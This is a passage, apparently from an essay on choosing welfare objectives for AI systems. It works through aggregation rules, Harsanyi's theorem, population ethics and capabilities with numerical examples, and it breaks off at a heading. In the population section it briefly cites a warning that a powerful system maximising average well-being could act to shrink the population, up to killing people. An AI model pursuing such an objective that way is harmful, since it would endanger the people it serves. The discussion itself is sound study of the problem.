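| Isoelastic, e = 0.5 | 20.00 | 19.60 | **20.07** |
| Nash product (same order as e = 1) | 729 | 1,296 | **1,344** |
| Isoelastic, e = 2 | −1.33 | **−0.67** | −0.73 |
| Maximin | 1 | **6** | 3 |

Only the order within each row matters, so the negative scores are not a problem. Plan A ranks first until e reaches about 0.47, plan C ranks first from there to about 1.11, and plan B ranks first above that. Each plan is best for some fairly moderate value of e.

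### What happens when a scale changes

Now suppose that Leo reports his well-being on a scale from 0 to 100 and the system doesn't adjust for this. His scores become 10, 60 and 30. The sums are then 37 for A, 78 for B and 53 for C, so a utilitarian system switches to B. Leo no longer appears to be the worst-off under any plan, and the lowest scores are 9 for A, 6 for B and 7 for C. A maximin system therefore switches from B to A, the worst plan for him. A system that uses the Nash product still chooses C, because all three products are ten times larger.

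This makes the Nash product attractive to a designer who can't put people on a common scale. But a tenfold increase in Leo's numbers could also mean that his life would really be ten times better, and then perhaps the choice should change. Sen's framework has trouble telling these cases apart because both produce the same list of numbers. Jacob Nebel has developed a version that replaces the numbers with the levels of well-being they stand for, which can distinguish a real change from a change of unit.

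The Nash product is also sensitive to where zero lies. If a life at 1 on the survey scale contains no well-being, every score is one point too high. Subtracting a point from each gives products of 0 for A, 625 for B and 588 for C, so B wins. The choices under the sum and maximin don't change, because everyone's score falls by the same amount. The isoelastic rules with e above zero have the same weakness as the Nash product.

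One solution is to multiply each person's gain over a fallback outcome d_i, such as what happens if the council does nothing:

W = (w_1 − d_1) × ... × (w_n − d_n)

Any constant someone adds to their own scale now cancels out. Hall and colleagues apply this to homes with solar panels on a grid that can't take all the power they produce. The operator doesn't know how much each household minds having its supply cut, so it can't add up their losses. It can still maximise the product of the households' gains over a complete cut-off. The resulting allocation is called proportional fairness, a principle also used in internet traffic control.

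The fallback for solar panels is fairly uncontroversial, but a person's fallback in life often reflects advantages they already have. Suppose that without a plan the first three residents would be at 5 and Leo at 0. The products are then 64 for A, 6 for B and 54 for C. The rule now chooses A, which leaves Leo at only 1, because his fallback is so low.

### Harsanyi's theorem

John Harsanyi's argument for the sum, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), starts from the utility theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. They had shown that someone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways acts as if maximising the expected value of a utility function. We can infer that function from the choices. For example, if Leo is indifferent between getting C for certain and a lottery with a 40 per cent chance of B and a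 60 per cent chance of A, his utility for C lies 40 per cent of the way from his utility for A up to his utility for B.

The theorem has three premises:

1. Each person's preferences between gambles fit expected utility theory.
2. The social preferences, on which the system acts, fit it too.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two gambles, the system is indifferent between them.

It follows that the system's utility function is a weighted sum of the individual ones, plus a constant that makes no difference to its choices:

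W = a_1 u_1 + a_2 u_2 + ... + a_n u_n

A two-person case shows why. Let (10, 0) be an outcome with a utility of 10 for the first person and 0 for the second, and let (0, 10) be the reverse. A coin toss between these outcomes gives each person an expected utility of 5. Both people are therefore indifferent between the toss and getting (5, 5) for sure, and the system must be too, by the third premise. The system values the toss at the average of its scores for (10, 0) and (0, 10), by the second premise, so its score for (5, 5) must equal that average.

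The same reasoning applies to any pair of outcomes and any odds. A function that gives every mixture of outcomes the probability-weighted average of their scores must be a weighted sum plus a constant. The weights are positive if the system must also prefer any gamble that is better for someone and worse for nobody.

If the two people have equal weights, (10, 0), (5, 5) and (0, 10) all get the same score, so equality adds nothing. The economist Peter Diamond objected to this in 1967. Harsanyi's premises also imply that tossing a coin for the benefit is no better than giving it to the first person, although the toss is surely fairer to the second person. Diamond rejected the second premise. A society can reasonably care about how people get their outcomes as well as the outcomes themselves.

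### What the theorem leaves open

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't specify the weights. A designer can multiply Leo's utility by 10 and divide his weight by 10 without changing any decision, so "equal weights" has no meaning until the designer specifies how different people's utility scales compare. The theorem also concerns one fixed set of preferences and doesn't require the weights to stay the same when those preferences change. Choosing the weights therefore requires the comparisons between people that the argument seemed to avoid.

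Machine learning systems often give everyone equal weight without anyone having decided that they should. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (Rosenfeld and Xu, 2026) points out that training a model for accuracy already maximises a welfare function in which every correct prediction is worth the same, whoever it concerns. It imagines a school that trains a model to predict which students will pass an exam if they get extra help. Selecting students by that prediction maximises the number of passes but ignores how much each student would benefit from passing.

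A deeper objection comes from Sen and the economist John Weymark. They deny that the quantities Harsanyi adds up are well-being. A von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function describes someone's choices between gambles, and those choices depend on their attitude to risk as well as on how good each outcome would be for them. Suppose all four residents are cautious and judge gambles by the expected value of 2√w, where w is their well-being. Then u_i is 2√w_i, and Harsanyi's sum becomes:

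W = 2√w_1 + 2√w_2 + 2√w_3 + 2√w_4

This is the isoelastic rule with e = 0.5, which chooses plan C. The theorem holds, but the rule it supports is prioritarian about well-being.

Greaves (2016), in *A Reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen–Weymark Debate on Utilitarianism*, replies that the objection assumes "well-being" has a precise numerical meaning before anyone has given it one. The ordinary use of the word doesn't settle whether w or 2√w is the right quantity. If so, a utilitarian may define well-being as the quantity revealed by people's preferences between gambles, and Harsanyi has done as much to defend utilitarianism as anyone could coherently ask. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, conceded that John Broome and Mathias Risse had found a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had missed, but he did not think it settled the dispute.

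Greaves's reply works better for a philosopher, who is free to define well-being by gambles, than for someone building a system on survey data, who already has a measure such as life satisfaction from 0 to 10. Harsanyi's theorem supports adding up those scores only if people would accept an even chance of 4 or 8 in exchange for a certain 6. A designer who wants to rely on the theorem should at least check whether they would.

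### Two veils of ignorance

In Harsanyi's second argument, someone chooses between the plans without knowing which resident they will be, with an equal chance of being each of them and having that person's tastes. He thought a rational chooser would maximise expected well-being, which here is the average: 7 for A, 6 for B and 6.5 for C. The chooser therefore picks A and accepts a one in four chance of being Leo.

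Rawls used a similar device, which he called the veil of ignorance, and reached a very different conclusion. Harsanyi's chooser treats every position as equally likely, but Rawls denied that people who know nothing about their chances are justified in assuming equal ones. His choosers are also setting the basic terms of a society they will live in permanently, so they can't make up for a bad result later, and some possible results would be intolerable. He argued that they would therefore make the worst position as good as possible, which in the example means choosing B.

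Harsanyi replied that maximin leads to absurd decisions in ordinary life. Someone in New York with a dull job would have to turn down a much better one in Chicago because the plane there might crash. Rawls accepted that maximin is a poor rule for everyday risks and defended it only for choosing the basic structure of a society. He also applied it to what he called primary goods, such as rights, opportunities and income, rather than to well-being. His defence of maximin therefore doesn't cover a system that uses it to draw up a hospital rota or lay out a street.

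The equal chances are the weaker part of Harsanyi's argument if they are meant to describe what the chooser knows. They are easier to defend as an expression of impartiality, since they give each person's life the same influence. But even an impartial chooser might be cautious, and one who judged the plans by the expected value of √w would choose C. The veil removes bias towards oneself but does not determine how much risk to accept, so the disagreement about e becomes a disagreement about how cautious the chooser should be.

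### The case for each rule

The utilitarian can say that a point of well-being is equally good whoever gets it, and that giving Leo's point extra weight means giving everyone else's less. Maximising the sum can still favour poorer people without giving them extra weight. If well-being rises with the logarithm of income, as some of the evidence in the previous section suggests, an extra $1,000 does about ten times as much for someone on $10,000 a year as for someone on $100,000. And if a system makes thousands of decisions in which different people gain and lose, maximising the sum will probably leave most people better off over time. This last argument fails when the same person keeps losing, as Leo would if every decision resembled plan A.

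Prioritarians think Leo has the strongest claim because his life would be going badly, regardless of how his neighbours were doing. Their view therefore avoids what Derek Parfit called the levelling-down objection to valuing equality for its own sake. Making better-off people worse off without helping anyone reduces inequality, but prioritarians see nothing good in it.

The main difficulty for prioritarians is risk. Suppose a coin toss will put one of two people at 9 and the other at 1, while a safe option puts both at 4.5. Each expects 5 from the toss, so both will prefer it if they care about their expected well-being. But the Nash product is 9 × 1 = 9 for the toss, however it lands, and 4.5 × 4.5 = 20.25 for the safe option, so a prioritarian system that uses it will overrule them both. A prioritarian can reply that one of them is certain to end up at 1 and will then wish the system had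 refused the toss. The system could instead apply the Nash product to people's expected levels, which favours the toss by 25 to 20.25 but ignores how badly the loser will fare.

People seem to judge equality by results in some settings and by chances in others. *What is the general Welfare?* (Manski, 2025) gives examples from American public life. Two people with the same income, deductions and exemptions must pay the same federal tax, and a lottery between a high bill and a low one would not be acceptable. Yet random tax audits, jury service and the Vietnam draft gave people equal chances but very unequal results.

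Egalitarians hold that it matters in itself how people fare compared with one another. Under plan A, Leo can complain that his neighbours have nine times what he has and did nothing to deserve it. A measure of inequality alone makes a bad objective, though. Hall and colleagues compare an outcome that costs two people 1 and 2 with one that costs them 3 each. The Gini index, a standard measure of inequality, favours the second, although it is worse for both. Egalitarians therefore usually combine equality with the average, for example by moving the average part of the way towards the lowest level:

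W = (1 − g) × average + g × lowest level

With g below one sixth this chooses A, and with g above one sixth it chooses B. The compromise plan C never wins.

Maximin and leximin also have the practical advantage of needing only levels. Stretching a survey scale can reverse a comparison of averages, as the previous section described, but it can't reverse a leximin ranking if the same stretching applies to everyone. However, these rules allow a tiny gain for the worst-off person to outweigh any loss to others. Maximin ranks a street where all four residents are at 1.1 above plan A. Both rules are also very sensitive to measurement errors. If 10,000 people all have a true level of 6 and the typical error in an answer is 1.3 points, the lowest recorded score will be around 1, and a maximin system would focus entirely on helping the person who gave that answer.

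For noisy survey scores, a moderate isoelastic rule seems the most defensible of these options because it gives the worst-off extra weight without letting one answer determine the result. A designer who uses this rule should report the range of e over which the chosen plan stays best, since nobody can defend an exact value.

### How much inequality people accept

A designer could estimate e by asking people about inequality. One method uses the economist Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket, which carries money from richer people to poorer ones and loses some on the way. The more leakage someone tolerates, the higher their e. With e = 1, moving a small amount from a person at 9 to a person at 3 is worthwhile as long as less than two thirds of it leaks away.

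The resulting value of e depends on what people are comparing, so a value estimated from one measure can't simply be applied to another. Suppose people say that an extra year of healthy life should count three times as much for a group that can expect 60 healthy years as for one that can expect 67. Because 60 and 67 are close together, this answer implies an e of about 10. With the same e, a gain for someone with a well-being score of 3 would count about 59,000 times as much as the same gain for someone with a score of 9.

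Answers about income can also lead to double counting. People may favour the poor because money does more good for them, or because they think the poor have a stronger claim to a given amount of well-being. A measure of well-being already accounts for the first reason, so combining it with an e estimated from income would count that reason twice.

Manski worries that economists' welfare functions may be far from the values people hold. He cites a review by Ernst Fehr and Gary Charness of experiments in which many people, though not all, care about how others fare. He proposes letting each person's utility include their own views about equality and then adding up the utilities. This respects people's differing views, but it changes what W measures. If affection for Ines is part of her friends' utility, her gains are counted again for each friend, and dislike of Leo counts against him. Economists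 usually leave such feelings out for this reason, and the same reason applies to a welfare objective.

### Putting people on one scale

Every rule in the example except the Nash product needs some way to relate one person's scale to another's. A common method is range normalisation, which gives each person's worst option a score of 0 and their best a score of 1. It doesn't require comparing people's feelings, and it stops people from gaining influence by using bigger numbers.

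The result depends on which options are on the list. Hall and colleagues give an example with costs, where lower is better. Option x costs two people 2 and 4, option y costs them 4 and 2, and option z costs them 3 each. Each person's costs have a range of 2, and dividing each cost by that person's range gives x and y the same total. If only z changes, so that it costs the first person 1 and the second 8, the ranges become 3 and 6. The totals are then 4/3 for x and 5/3 for y, so x wins. An engineer could change the choice between two plans by adding a third that nobody would adopt.

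Range normalisation also treats everyone as having the same amount at stake. If one person is choosing between two films and another between pain and relief, each person's best option still scores 1 and the worst 0. The philosopher Daniel Hausman raised a related objection about two men, one fully satisfied with cheap food and the other only with caviar. The method counts them as equally well off when each gets what he wants, which is not obviously fair to the man with modest tastes.

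Variance normalisation divides each person's scores by their standard deviation across the options. This reduces the influence of a single extreme option because all the options affect the standard deviation, but the result then depends on how the designer counts the options. Suppose the first option gives Ana one point, the second gives Ben one point, and the third gives neither of them any points. Each person's standard deviation is 0.47, and the first two options tie. If Ana's option is listed twice under different names, her standard deviation rises to 0.50 and Ben's falls to 0.43, so Ben's option wins. This is a serious weakness in a system that generates its own list of possible actions, since near-duplicates are almost inevitable. The method also hides real differences in how much people have at stake.

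Ng's *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* defends a unit that doesn't depend on the options. The unit, an idea from the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth, is a just perceivable increment of happiness, the smallest improvement a person can notice. If one such step is worth the same for everyone, a system can in principle count the steps each person gains or loses. But two people might rise from the same misery to the same joy, one noticing forty steps and the other only twenty. Counting steps would give the first person's improvement twice the weight, even if the only difference is how finely they notice their feelings.

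## Populations whose size the system can change

The same four people lived on the street under every plan the council considered. Suppose another plan includes cheap family housing, and two couples each have a child they would not otherwise have had. Without the housing, there are four people with a well-being of 6 each. With it, there are six people with a well-being of 5 each. Total well-being rises from 24 to 30, while the average falls from 6 to 5.

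If the number of residents had stayed fixed, the two rules would always have agreed, because dividing every total by four doesn't change their order. A designer who has settled on the sum for a fixed group therefore still has to choose between the total and the average when the group's size can change. Greaves points out in *Population axiology* that many ordinary decisions raise this question. Hospitals that give priority to younger patients save people who may go on to have children, and climate policy affects how many people the Earth can support.

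### Total and average well-being

The total view keeps the utilitarian sum, but n can now differ from one option to the next:

W = w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n

The total view needs a scale on which 0 is a neutral life, neither good nor bad for the person living it. The view is appealing because if a happy life is good, two seem better than one.

The total view ranks a trillion people at 0.1 above 10 billion people at 8, because the totals are 100 billion and 80 billion. Derek Parfit called this the repugnant conclusion: for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, some much larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Ryberg (2019) quotes his original wording in *Repugnant Conclusion*. In *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies*, Arrhenius (2000) uses Parfit's example of such a life: working on an assembly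 line, eating potatoes and listening to Muzak.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Repugnant Conclusion* sets out another of Parfit's arguments for this conclusion, one that doesn't start from the total view. It begins with 10 billion people at a well-being level of 8. Adding 10 billion more at 2, whose lives are worth living and who take nothing from anyone, doesn't seem to make the world worse. Moving everybody to 5.5 then raises the average from 5 to 5.5 and removes the inequality, so it seems to be an improvement. If so, 20 billion people at 5.5 are better than 10 billion at 8, and repeating the steps leads to an enormous population at 0.1. The argument assumes that, of any two populations, either one is better or they are equally good.

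Some philosophers accept the repugnant conclusion. Greaves describes attempts to explain the intuition against it as a bias, and people are certainly poor at imagining numbers as large as a trillion. *The Problem with Longtermism* (Hyde, 2023) reports a 2021 statement in which William MacAskill and more than two dozen others said that avoiding the conclusion should no longer be the field's central goal. Hyde disagrees. He thinks the near-certainty of the premises makes the argument a paradox and is not a reason to accept the result.

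The average view avoids the problem, since 8 is more than 0.1:

W = (w_1 + w_2 + ... + w_n) / n

Averaging, which Hibbard suggested in 2006, has problems besides those caused by his treatment of the dead. Suppose 100 people each have a well-being of 8. Adding 50 people at 3 lowers the average to 6.33, while adding 5 people at −10 lowers it only to 7.14. The average view therefore ranks creating five lives of torment above creating fifty worthwhile ones, which Arrhenius calls the sadistic conclusion. Parfit also imagined a hell in which any new children would suffer slightly less than everyone else. Each child would raise the average, so the average view implies that the people there ought to have children.

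### Critical levels and other compromises

Critical-level views count a new life as an improvement only if it is above some positive level c:

W = (w_1 − c) + (w_2 − c) + ... + (w_n − c)

With c = 1, the 10 billion people at 8 score 70 billion and the trillion at 0.1 score −900 billion. But a large enough population just above the critical level can still outscore a smaller, better-off one. With c = 3, a trillion people at 3.1 score 100 billion, while the 10 billion at 8 score 50 billion. Parfit (2016) described this as a weaker form of the repugnant conclusion.

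A designer can make that easier to accept by raising c until lives just above it are fairly good, but then every life between 0 and c lowers the world's score. With c = 3, creating ten people at 2 changes the score by −10, while creating one person at −5 changes it by −8. The view therefore ranks creating the one person who suffers above creating the ten, and such cases get worse as c rises.

Ng's compromise multiplies average well-being by a function of population size that grows more and more slowly towards a fixed limit. It resembles the total view for small populations and the average view for large ones, but it doesn't avoid the sadistic conclusion either. In Arrhenius's example, one person has a well-being of 100, and each additional person adds 0.9 times as much to the multiplier as the one before. Adding two people at 1 gives (1 + 0.9 + 0.81) × 34, or about 92. Adding one person at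 −1 scores higher, at (1 + 0.9) × 49.5, or about 94.

### Counting only some people

Many people reject the idea that a possible child's happiness is a reason to create the child. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote, "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people." Views that try to capture this intuition are called person-affecting.

The obvious way to be neutral about adding a person is to say that it leaves the world exactly as good as before. John Broome showed that this fails, because if adding a child with a welfare of 5 is exactly as good as adding nobody, and so is adding the same child with a welfare of 100, then the two ways of adding the child are equally good, which is absurd. Hyde calls the argument circular because it assumes that the welfare of possible people matters. But someone can be neutral about having a child and still think that, if the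 child is going to exist, 100 is better than 5.

Another version counts only the people who will exist whatever the system does:

W = sum of w_i over people who exist under every available option

Suppose a system chooses between two energy policies. The choice affects who meets whom and when, so after a century nobody alive under one policy would have existed under the other. If one leads to 10 billion people with a well-being of 8 and the other to 10 billion with a well-being of −8, this rule scores both generations at zero. Hibbard's 2014 list has the same problem because it leaves out newcomers.

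Greaves describes a further difficulty, which a mother and her possible child can illustrate.

| Option | Mother | Child |
|---|---|---|
| First | 8 | 2 |
| Second | 7 | 9 |
| Third | 7 | does not exist |

If only the first two options are available, both people count, and the second option wins 16 to 10. Adding the third option, in which the child does not exist, means the child stops counting, so the first option wins 8 to 7. A system that generates its own options could therefore reverse its decision by generating one more.

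Harm-minimising versions add up how far each existing person falls short of the best life they could have had:

W = −(sum over existing people of best available w_i − actual w_i)

Under this rule, creating a happy child who could not have been happier scores 0, the same as creating nobody. But if the child's well-being could have been 9.5, creating the child with a well-being of 9 scores −0.5.

### Where zero lies

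A system that uses survey answers and the total view also has to know which answer describes a neutral life. With s_i for a person's life satisfaction score and z for the neutral point, the total becomes:

W = (s_1 − z) + (s_2 − z) + ... + (s_n − z)

A person whose well-being is 4 adds 2 to the total if the neutral point is 2 and subtracts 1 if it is 5. The neutral point makes no difference when the options contain the same people for the same length of time, but it matters when a system compares better lives with longer or additional ones. The Happier Lives Institute's *Can we trust wellbeing surveys?* called the evidence on where the neutral point lies "critically scarce".

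*Current estimates of the neutral point and some conceptual notes* (Dupret and Plant, 2026) collects eight survey estimates, converted where necessary to a 0–10 scale.

| What the survey asked about | Average answer | People asked |
|---|---|---|
| The step of the ladder at which life is worse than dying | 0.56 | 70 in Ghana and Kenya |
| When life is no longer worth living | 1.26 | 79 in the UK |
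| Trading length of life against quality | 2.00 | 75 in the UK |
| Policies that save people from dying | 2.39 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The level at which they would rather be alive than dead | 2.49 | 35, probably in the UK |
| Policies that save people from non-existence | 2.54 | 1,800 in Brazil, China and the UK |
| The balance between satisfied and dissatisfied | 5.30 | 128 in the UK |
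| The lowest acceptable level for living an extra year | 6.05 | 101, probably in the UK |

The mean is 2.82, but it combines answers to questions with different meanings. Most of the samples are small, and several of the studies are unpublished, including the source of the figure of 2 in the UK Treasury's guidance.

The choice of neutral point greatly affects the value of extending a life. If a treatment gives someone 30 more years at 7, it is worth 60 WELLBYs with a neutral point of 5 and 150 with a neutral point of 2. Dupret and Plant see problems with setting it at either 5 or 0. With a neutral point of 5, a system would count prolonging the lives of the many people who score below 5 as a harm, even though the midpoint seems natural for someone who is neither satisfied nor dissatisfied. A neutral point of 0 implies that no life can be bad, even one of constant agony. Dupret and Plant suggest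 that the answer may depend on the account of well-being. A hedonist has reason to use the middle of a happiness scale, while someone who identifies well-being with life satisfaction might let each person decide where the neutral point lies.

The neutral point is also easy to confuse with a critical level. Setting z at 5 ranks populations the same way as setting z at 2 and c at 3. One designer may think a life at 4 is bad for the person living it, and another may think it is good but not good enough to be worth creating. Their systems would rank populations the same way, even though the designers disagree about whether someone at 4 has reason to go on living.

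### One formula with two settings

Economists can put several of these views into one formula and let a user pick the settings. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, do this while asking how much risk of human extinction a society should accept for faster growth from AI. Their function has a parameter μ for inequality and a parameter ν for population size. With n people alive, y_i for each person's consumption and u for the utility it brings, a slightly corrected version is:

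m = ((y_1^μ + ... + y_n^μ) / n)^(1/μ)

W = n^ν × u(m)

The printed version leaves out the division by n, so population size also enters through m. The full objective sums W over time, after discounting and allowing for extinction risk.

For two people who consume 1 and 9, m is 5 when μ = 1 and 1.8 when μ = −1, and it approaches 1 as μ goes to −∞. Setting μ and ν to 1 gives a total view, apart from any effect of inequality on individual utility, and changing ν to 0 gives the corresponding average view. With ν at 0 and a very negative μ, only the worst-off person matters.

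Growiec and Prettner warn that the average view would give a powerful system a reason to keep the population small, by anything "from birth control policies to outright killing". The incentive to kill arises because they average only over the people alive at each moment. Greaves averages over everyone who ever lives, so killing an unhappy person would not remove that person from the average.

A compromise value of ν, between 0 and 1, raises the number of people at low well-being needed to outscore a smaller, better-off population, but a large enough number still wins. When everyone in a population has the same level of well-being w, the score becomes n^ν × w. The trillion people at 0.1 then beat the 10 billion at 8 only if 100^ν is more than 80, which requires ν to be above about 0.95. With ν at 0.5, it would take more than 64 trillion people at 0.1. The same setting also leads to the sadistic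 conclusion. Starting from 100 people at 8, adding 50 people at 0.1 gives a score of about 66, while adding one person at −5 gives about 79.

In Growiec and Prettner's simulations, the population parameter, ν, is included in the discount rate and not shown separately. If the population grows by 1 per cent a year, an annual discount rate of 2 per cent stays at 2 per cent when ν = 0 and falls to 1 per cent when ν = 1. A perpetual benefit of one unit a year is then worth 50 units when ν = 0 and 100 units when ν = 1. Someone who checked only the discount rate could easily miss that it also determines whether extra people count.

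### Arrhenius's theorem

Parfit hoped that someone would find a fully satisfactory rule, which he called Theory X. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, proves that no ranking of populations meets all of these conditions:

1. If two populations are the same size, one is perfectly equal, and everyone in it is better off than everyone in the other, then it is better.
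2. Giving enough people excellent lives instead of barely worthwhile ones is at least as good as giving one other person a slight improvement.
3. Lowering one person slightly is at least as good as leaving things alone if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
4. There is some number of people with bad enough lives such that adding any number of people with worthwhile lives instead is at least as good.
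5. Whatever population already exists, adding some number of excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of terrible lives together with any number of barely worthwhile ones.

The total view breaks the fifth condition. A billion people at −10 and a trillion at 0.1 have a total well-being of 90 billion, while 10 billion people at 8 have a total of 80 billion, so the total view prefers the first population. Arrhenius calls this the very repugnant conclusion, and it is much harder to accept than the original repugnant conclusion because it includes people in agony. The average and critical-level views break the fourth condition.

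Some philosophers try to avoid the theorem's conclusion by questioning its assumptions. Greaves reports that some defend rules whose ranking of two populations depends on the other options available, as in the case of the mother and child. Others deny that a series of small steps connects an excellent life with a barely worthwhile one, which lets them hold that no number of barely worthwhile lives could match enough excellent ones. The second response helps less when a system acts under uncertainty, because small changes in the probability of an excellent life can take the place of small changes in quality.

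### Giving up the exact ranking

A powerful system, like Muehlhauser and Helm's genie, could create the cases in which its theory goes wrong. Eckersley (2018), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, uses results like Arrhenius's to argue that such a system should not have an exact utility function. Any such function would violate some condition that people hold firmly, and the system would still act on the function.

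Eckersley considers two alternatives. A partial ordering ranks some pairs of options and leaves others unranked. An uncertain ordering assigns probabilities to several complete rankings.

The theorems set a minimum for how much a partial or uncertain ordering must leave unsettled. Parfit's argument about adding people contains three judgements that cannot all be true: adding 10 billion people at welfare level 2 does no harm, putting everyone at 5.5 is then an improvement, and the original 10 billion at 8 are better than 20 billion at 5.5. A partial ordering must leave at least two of these open, because any two imply that the third is false. With an uncertain ordering, every complete ranking violates at least one judgement, so the three probabilities of violation add up to at least 1, and at least one of them must be 1/3 or more. For n conflicting judgements, this minimum is 1/n. Arrhenius's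 theorem of 2000 has three conditions to meet and three conclusions to avoid, so its minimum is 1/6.

Neither alternative refutes Arrhenius's 2011 proof, which already allows for incomplete rankings. A ranking that leaves a condition open doesn't satisfy that condition. But with either alternative, the system doesn't have to act against a condition with complete confidence, which is useful if its actions are hard to reverse.

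The drawback is that the system sometimes can't rank its options. Suppose it gives the total view a probability of 0.5, the average view 0.3 and a critical-level view 0.2, and prefers one option to another only when views with a combined probability of at least 0.9 agree. It then has no preference between the 10 billion people at 8 and the trillion at 0.1. Maximising the average score across the three views would rank them, but the system would then have an exact utility function again. The system could instead ask people, but some decisions can't wait for an answer, and doing nothing in the meantime also affects who will exist.

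Leaving comparisons open can also lead a system to a plan that it ranks below its original one. If it can't rank the trillion people against 10 billion at either 8 or 7.9, it might replace a plan for 10 billion at 8 with the plan for a trillion, then replace that with a plan for 10 billion at 7.9. Neither change goes against its ranking, but the last plan is worse than the first. A rule against choosing anything worse than a plan it has already given up would prevent this, provided the system kept a record of those plans.

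Designers can't avoid the theorems by leaving every comparison between different populations open. Parfit objected that, if outcomes are never better or worse in themselves, a world full of suffering is no worse than one where everyone has a very good life. A more useful partial ordering would rank two populations whenever the total, average and critical-level views agree. All three rank 10 billion people at 8 above 10 billion at −8. They disagree about the trillion at 0.1, so the system would have to leave that choice to people.

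## Putting rights, resources and capabilities into the objective

Every rule in the last two sections ranks outcomes only by people's levels of well-being. Manski traces the word "welfarism" for this approach to Amartya Sen, who thought it very restrictive. Under plan A for the street, Leo's well-being is 1, and the plan's score is the same whether he is ill, has gambled away his savings, or has lost his home because the council seized it. Rawls, Sen and Nozick each thought a theory of the good society needs some of this missing information.

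### Contentment with deprivation

In 1944, a year after the Bengal famine, a survey near Calcutta asked widows and widowers about their health. Sen reported that 48.5 per cent of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although he regarded the widows as the more deprived group. Philosophers use the term "adaptive preferences" for cases where people stop wanting what they cannot have. Jon Elster, who wrote a book on the subject in 1983, compared such people to the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he can't reach are sour.

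Suppose a woman rates her life 8 out of 10, though her parents took her out of school when she was ten. In a literacy class she would learn what she has missed, and her rating would fall to 7. A system that maximises life satisfaction would cancel the class, and one that satisfies her present desires would not offer it because she does not yet want it.

Critics think this argument shows too little respect for people's own judgement. Uma Narayan and Serene Khader point out that women who go along with an unjust custom often know it is unjust and are getting the best deal they can. Elizabeth Barnes makes a similar point about disabled people who say their lives go well. Anyone who dismisses their answers as adaptation assumes what is in dispute, that disability makes a life worse. If an AI system may discount any answer that seems too positive, nothing people say can count against its designer's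 own view of a good life.

Both sides can accept a system that offers the class and lets the woman decide whether to attend. The system only needs to count her lack of schooling separately from how she feels about it, without treating her contentment as false. That requires measuring what people have or what they are able to do.

### Primary goods and the order of principles

In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), Rawls chose to measure people's shares of primary goods, which are useful to people whatever else they want: basic rights and liberties, opportunities, the powers that come with positions of responsibility, income and wealth, and the social conditions for self-respect. He argued that people behind the veil of ignorance would choose two principles for distributing these goods. The first gives everyone the same basic liberties, such as freedom of speech and conscience, the vote, and protection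 from arbitrary arrest. The second allows social and economic inequalities only if everyone has a fair chance at the better positions and the inequalities bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged (the difference principle).

Suppose one tax system gives three groups incomes of £15,000, £25,000 and £90,000, and another gives them £20,000, £24,000 and £50,000. Under the difference principle, the second system is better because its poorest group has more. For the same reason, it is also better than a system that gives everyone £18,000, even though everyone in that system has an equal income.

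The difference principle applies to primary goods rather than happiness, which can change who gets priority. If the poorest group rate their lives at 7 and the richest group rate theirs at 5, a maximin rule for happiness gives priority to the rich, while the difference principle gives it to the poor. Rawls thought that adults bear some responsibility for their tastes, so a man who is miserable without fine wine has no claim to a larger income. A government can also check incomes and voting rights far more easily than feelings.

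Rawls put his principles in a lexical order, in which a later principle matters only among options that do equally well on the earlier ones:

1. Keep the options that secure everyone's basic liberties.
2. Of these, keep the ones with the fairest opportunities.
3. Of these, choose the one that gives the least advantaged the most income and wealth.

No utility function can reproduce an order that puts any gain in liberty above any gain in income when liberty and income both vary continuously, as Korinek and Balwit observed about freedom and comfort. Each level of liberty would need its own range of utility numbers, running from low incomes to high ones, and these ranges could not overlap. Each range would therefore contain a fraction that no other range contains. But a continuous scale of liberty has more levels than there are fractions, so not every level can have its own range.

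A practical problem arises sooner. If a system measures liberty on a fine scale, two options almost never tie, and income never affects the choice. An engineer might decide to ignore small differences in liberty, say those below 0.07, but this can produce a cycle:

| Option | Liberty | Income of the poorest |
|---|---|---|
| X | 1.00 | £10,000 |
| Y | 0.95 | £12,000 |
| Z | 0.90 | £14,000 |

Y beats X on income because their liberty scores are close enough to count as tied, and Z beats Y for the same reason. But X beats Z on liberty, because a gap of 0.10 is too large to count as a tie. Rawls largely avoids this problem by listing the liberties that a society must guarantee, which makes the first step closer to a pass-or-fail test. He also gives liberty this priority only in societies with the means to secure it.

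### Capabilities

Sen objected in his 1979 lecture *Equality of What?* that people differ in what they can do with the same goods. An index of income gives the same score to two women who each have £20,000 a year, even if one of them uses a wheelchair and spends £6,000 of it on taxis because she can't board the buses.

Sen looked instead at functionings, which are the things a person does or is, such as being well fed or taking part in local politics. A person's capability set contains all the combinations of functionings open to them. A simplified version of his notation is:

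Q_i = { f_i(x) : x in X_i }

X_i contains the bundles of goods that person i could get, and f_i gives the functionings the person would achieve with each bundle. Q_i is the person's capability set. The two women have the same X but different f's. A council can enlarge the second woman's set by giving her money, which changes X, or by putting ramps on the buses, which changes f.

Sen's best-known example of why the whole set matters compares a person who is fasting with one who is starving. Both are undernourished, but only the person fasting could eat. A system that scored functionings alone would treat the two cases alike. So would a system that scored each set by the option the person chooses, because taking away every other option would not lower the score.

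Martha Nussbaum turned capabilities into a list of ten: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation with other people; relations with other species; play; and control over one's political and material environment. She sets a threshold for each and holds that a just society brings every citizen above all ten. With c_ij for person i's level of capability j, and t_j for the threshold, the requirement is:

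c_ij ≥ t_j for every person i and every capability j

Excellent health care therefore can't make up for having no vote. Sen declined to endorse a fixed list of capabilities because he thought each society should choose its own through public discussion. Whoever writes the list, capabilities are hard for an AI system to observe, because records can show that a woman didn't vote but not whether she was free to.

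### What a floor does

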